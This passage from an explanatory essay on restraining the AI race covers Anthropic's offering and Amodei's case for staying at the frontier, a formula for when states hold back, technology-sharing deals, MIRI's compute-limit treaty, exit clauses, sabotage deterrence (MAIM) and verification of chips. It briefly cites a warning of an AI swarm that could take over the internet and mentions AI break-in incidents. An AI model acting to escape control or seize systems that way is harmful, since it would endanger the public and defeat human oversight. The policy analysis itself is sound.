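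Anthropic went ahead with its own offering on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised this way (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A leaked prospectus had warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ten days before the offering, Anthropic had published results for a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon was one of the speakers.

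Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives several reasons for staying in the race:

- He expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine.
- He does not want authoritarian states to build it first.
- He thinks it can be safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.
- A company at the front can push its competitors to be more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it.

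Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example without leading the field. He also says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

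RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with the same logic as Katzke and Futerman's example, in which the United States builds a superintelligence for fear that China will. If Anthropic's leaders think things have an 80 percent chance of going well if they build advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does, then by their estimate, letting the competitor build it would double the risk of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 percent.

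But the leaders of every company could believe this about themselves. If five companies each think they are the most careful, all five will keep going, even though at least four are wrong. Greater fear does not solve this problem, because it makes each company more anxious to keep the technology out of the others' hands.

A rule that applied to every company would remove this reason to continue, which is one argument for the law that Amodei wants. He proposes letting the government block the training or use of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Campaigning for such a law could cost Anthropic future profits if Congress passes it, but until then the company can keep raising money and building models.

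### Is it too early to judge?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly accepted a limit on what it could build. Months of alarm, including warnings from those who best understand the technology, had led to talks, an alert channel, a voluntary accord and a few weeks of delay. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that governments would take only steps that left their position in the race unchanged. The chip restrictions fit this view, since the United States was trying to extend its lead while discussing common dangers.

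However, nuclear restraint also started with small steps. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and on the Partial Test Ban Treaty about two months after that. The United States and China agreed on an alert channel within about two months of the first reports of AI break-ins. If they followed the 1963 timetable, they would have until about May 2027 to agree on an actual limit, so the lack of one in December 2026 is only weak evidence that they won't.

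The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to nuclear war, whereas the AI incidents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The test ban also required relatively little sacrifice, and limits on missile launchers, which constrained the arms race itself, came almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis.

There may not be that much time with AI. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei warned of a swarm that could take over the internet some time between March and September 2027. If he is right, governments will have to move much faster than they did in the 1960s. If that period passes without a disaster, there may be more time to negotiate, but many politicians will probably decide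 that he was exaggerating.

Anthropic has to decide sooner. In January it can start the delayed training or wait longer, and no law requires its competitors to wait too.

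## What could be added to fear to make AI restraint last?

A law or treaty could change what companies and governments choose without making anyone more afraid. A party holds back when the harm it expects its restraint to prevent, Δp × L, is greater than G + R, the gain it gives up plus the harm that unrestrained rivals can then do to it. Fear raises the left side, but negotiators can also lower the right side. They can offer something in return for restraint, limit how much each party gives up, or agree on when the restraint will end. They can also threaten cheats with a penalty, P, so that the condition becomes

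**Δp × L + P > G + R**

In the invented two-state example, restraint was worth 100 to a state that trusted its rival, but cheating would gain it 110, so it was tempted to cheat. A treaty that lowered the gain from cheating to 95, or set a penalty of 15 for it, would remove the temptation even if ministers' fear did not increase.

### A share of the technology

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager for the research organisation GovAI, models a deal between a country that leads in AI and one that is behind. The leader shares some of its technology, and the follower stops trying to build the most powerful AI. This reduces the gains that the follower would give up through restraint.

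The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons run civilian nuclear programmes. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed only that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop weapons technology from spreading. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, so the superpowers added a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

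In Stafford and Trager's model, each country decides in every round whether to do research. Research costs money and may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both countries. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later round, and the loser is harmed.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it gives the follower an older discovery, so the gap between the countries stays the same. The follower gets tested technology without doing the research, and both countries have fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, both go back to racing.

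A follower that is close behind may prefer to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is far behind, the leader may see no reason to share. In one numerical example, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the follower would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would. The range of gaps at which the deal works depends on how much countries gain from ordinary advances in AI. If they gain little, a distant follower gives up anyway, and if they gain a great deal, the deal doesn't work at any gap.

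Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per round, the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share, whatever the size of its lead.

Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. If the leader offered money instead, the gap between them would widen with every discovery, and the leader could stop paying once the follower was too far behind to be a threat. A follower that saw this coming would race while it still had a chance.

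The main weakness of the deal is that it lets the leader keep building, though the leader may feel less pressure to cut corners without a rival racing against it. In the model, accidents happen during research, and transformative AI itself is simply a prize. If the real danger is that the winner loses control of it, the follower has agreed to stand aside while the leader takes that risk.

The shared technology could also help the follower cheat. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. It is hard to say whether America's lead over China is in the right range, because nobody has worked out how many months of real progress equal one discovery in the model.

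### A halt that leaves existing AI in use

Another way to lower G is to let people keep the AI they already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that tries to do this. It would also lower R by binding the United States and China at the same time. Its main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

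- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, so every leading developer would have to stop training new general-purpose models at the frontier. People could still use existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

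The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Each year, such research has cut the operations needed to reach a given capability to about a third of what they were the year before. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years from now, and developers could train it without any monitoring.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They think this could take decades. A country might lose little in the first two years, but it would lose much more over twenty, and a government no longer afraid would then have a strong reason to abandon the halt.

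Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. But they doubt that anything less would work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

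Under the draft treaty, a council made up at first of only the United States and China would have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Bernard Baruch faced a similar problem in 1946, when the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto over punishments. The treaty would partly make up for this weakness by protecting whistleblowers and letting each country use its own spies and satellites.

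The draft may also have come too late. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. According to Amodei, AI had already begun to speed up AI research by September 2026.

### An agreed way out

A credible way out could persuade a government to sign an agreement it would otherwise refuse, because it gives up much less under a temporary halt than under a permanent ban.

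Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four criteria for judging possible conditions for relaxing the limits. In order of importance, a condition should reflect whether the danger has really fallen, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. The table gives Finke's ratings of the main options.

| What would end or loosen the limits | Reflects the danger | Leaves governments free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
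|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdrawing over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A lack of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Nothing specified in advance | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Every criterion for ending a halt in AI development has weaknesses. Progress in safety matters most, but experts disagree about how to measure it, and companies would work hard to satisfy the wording of any test rather than its purpose. A lack of incidents is easier to check, but it is weak evidence of how more powerful systems would behave, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident on purpose.

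Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also leave early with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long.

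An end date makes an agreement easier to sign, but it may make it harder to keep. Companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the last years stockpiling chips and preparing to train larger models. Each government worries that its rival is better prepared, so R rises as the date approaches. If the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, the threat to stop cooperating also becomes a weaker deterrent, because cooperation is about to stop anyway. Governments in a trust dilemma could still keep their promises to the last day if each trusted the other to do so.

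The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, allowed members to leave after about 14 years if they gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The terms let Japan leave legally once it decided that the limits no longer suited it.

### Penalties for those outside

Members could also restrict trade with countries that stay out, as members of the ozone treaty did. In Scher and colleagues' draft, members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. The chip restrictions would lower an outsider's G, because it would gain less from staying out, and sanctions would add to P. The chip restrictions could work well against smaller countries because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

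Penalties and rewards would work less well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold as a penalty. It could offer to lift the restrictions as a reward, but in 2024 it refused to do so in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. It is also hard to imagine any group of countries imposing sanctions that would stop the United States from building AI it thought essential to its security.

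### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a penalty that does not depend on trade. If a country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks or bombing if necessary. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

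Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see one clear advantage in mutual sabotage because it makes rivals slow down instead of speeding up. But they warn that if AI projects became secure against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Sabotage would also be a doubtful deterrent to a country that expected an enormous gain. In the two-state example, if its rival holds back, a state that would gain 110 ends up at −10 by building and at −20 by holding back. If saboteurs destroy its project before it can cause a disaster, the state returns to −20, which is no worse than if it had held back. Suppose it also loses the 20 it spent on the project. It will then hold back only if it thinks sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If it would gain 1,000, that chance has to be above about 98 percent.

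MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that sabotage could be so reliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed equipment for enriching uranium, probably damaged only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Developers could restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. In simulation exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but only delayed them. To deter a determined country, a rival might therefore have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

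A rival also has to know when to strike, which is hard because AI improves in many small steps and a new model can become more capable after its main training is over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether countries could reliably follow each other's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate.

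Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the comparison with the Cold War is also misleading. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr fears this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, defends the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a country seeking total power, and predicts that ideas about what counts as aggression will change. Both claims may be right, but they do not make sabotage more likely to work.

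Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their societies better able to withstand AI attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. A country that can survive a rival's lead has a smaller R, so it risks less by holding back. But Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling far behind, so his plan would make war less likely without slowing AI.

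### Why all of this needs checking

Penalties deter only cheats who expect to get caught, and cheating could be hidden. A follower could accept the leader's technology while doing research in secret, a government could train a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, and members could fake the safety results that would end a halt.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chips are easier to count, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder, and most of the technical methods for it need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think that, in the meantime, giving inspectors more access could often make up for the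 missing technology.

Inspection need not be perfect, because fear of accidents can partly replace it. Stafford and Trager found that some sharing deals work even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing research, for example when accidents would be so harmful that secret research isn't worth the risk.

But some of the proposals conflict. A list of every large data centre would help inspectors, but also a country planning sabotage. In 1946 the Soviet Union had the same worry, that inspections would help American bombers find targets. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI equipment to protect it from attack, while Scher and colleagues want to find it all and bring it together under monitoring.

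### Could any of this begin without fear?

Technology sharing comes closest, because a country that is behind might agree to it just to get the technology. Chip restrictions have already begun without a shared fear of AI. But both mainly hold back the weaker country and leave the stronger one free to continue.

An agreement that also bound the leader in AI would require more fear of AI. Finke assumes that its signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Scher and colleagues expect political leaders to act once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as greater openness, while support grows.

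In the two-state example, the gain from building is 110. If ministers think that building adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, a treaty has to make up a difference of only 10. If they think it adds one point, the difference is 100. Side benefits and penalties can make up for a small shortage of fear but are unlikely to replace fear altogether.

Better information about rivals might also help. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint has a smaller R than many officials in Washington assume.

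Once restraint has begun, these tools could keep it going for a while after the fear fades, but penalties work only if someone still cares enough to impose them. A more reliable method would be to make restraint hard to undo, as Germany did by closing its reactors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their treaty would instead leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a country could break it and start training again quickly.
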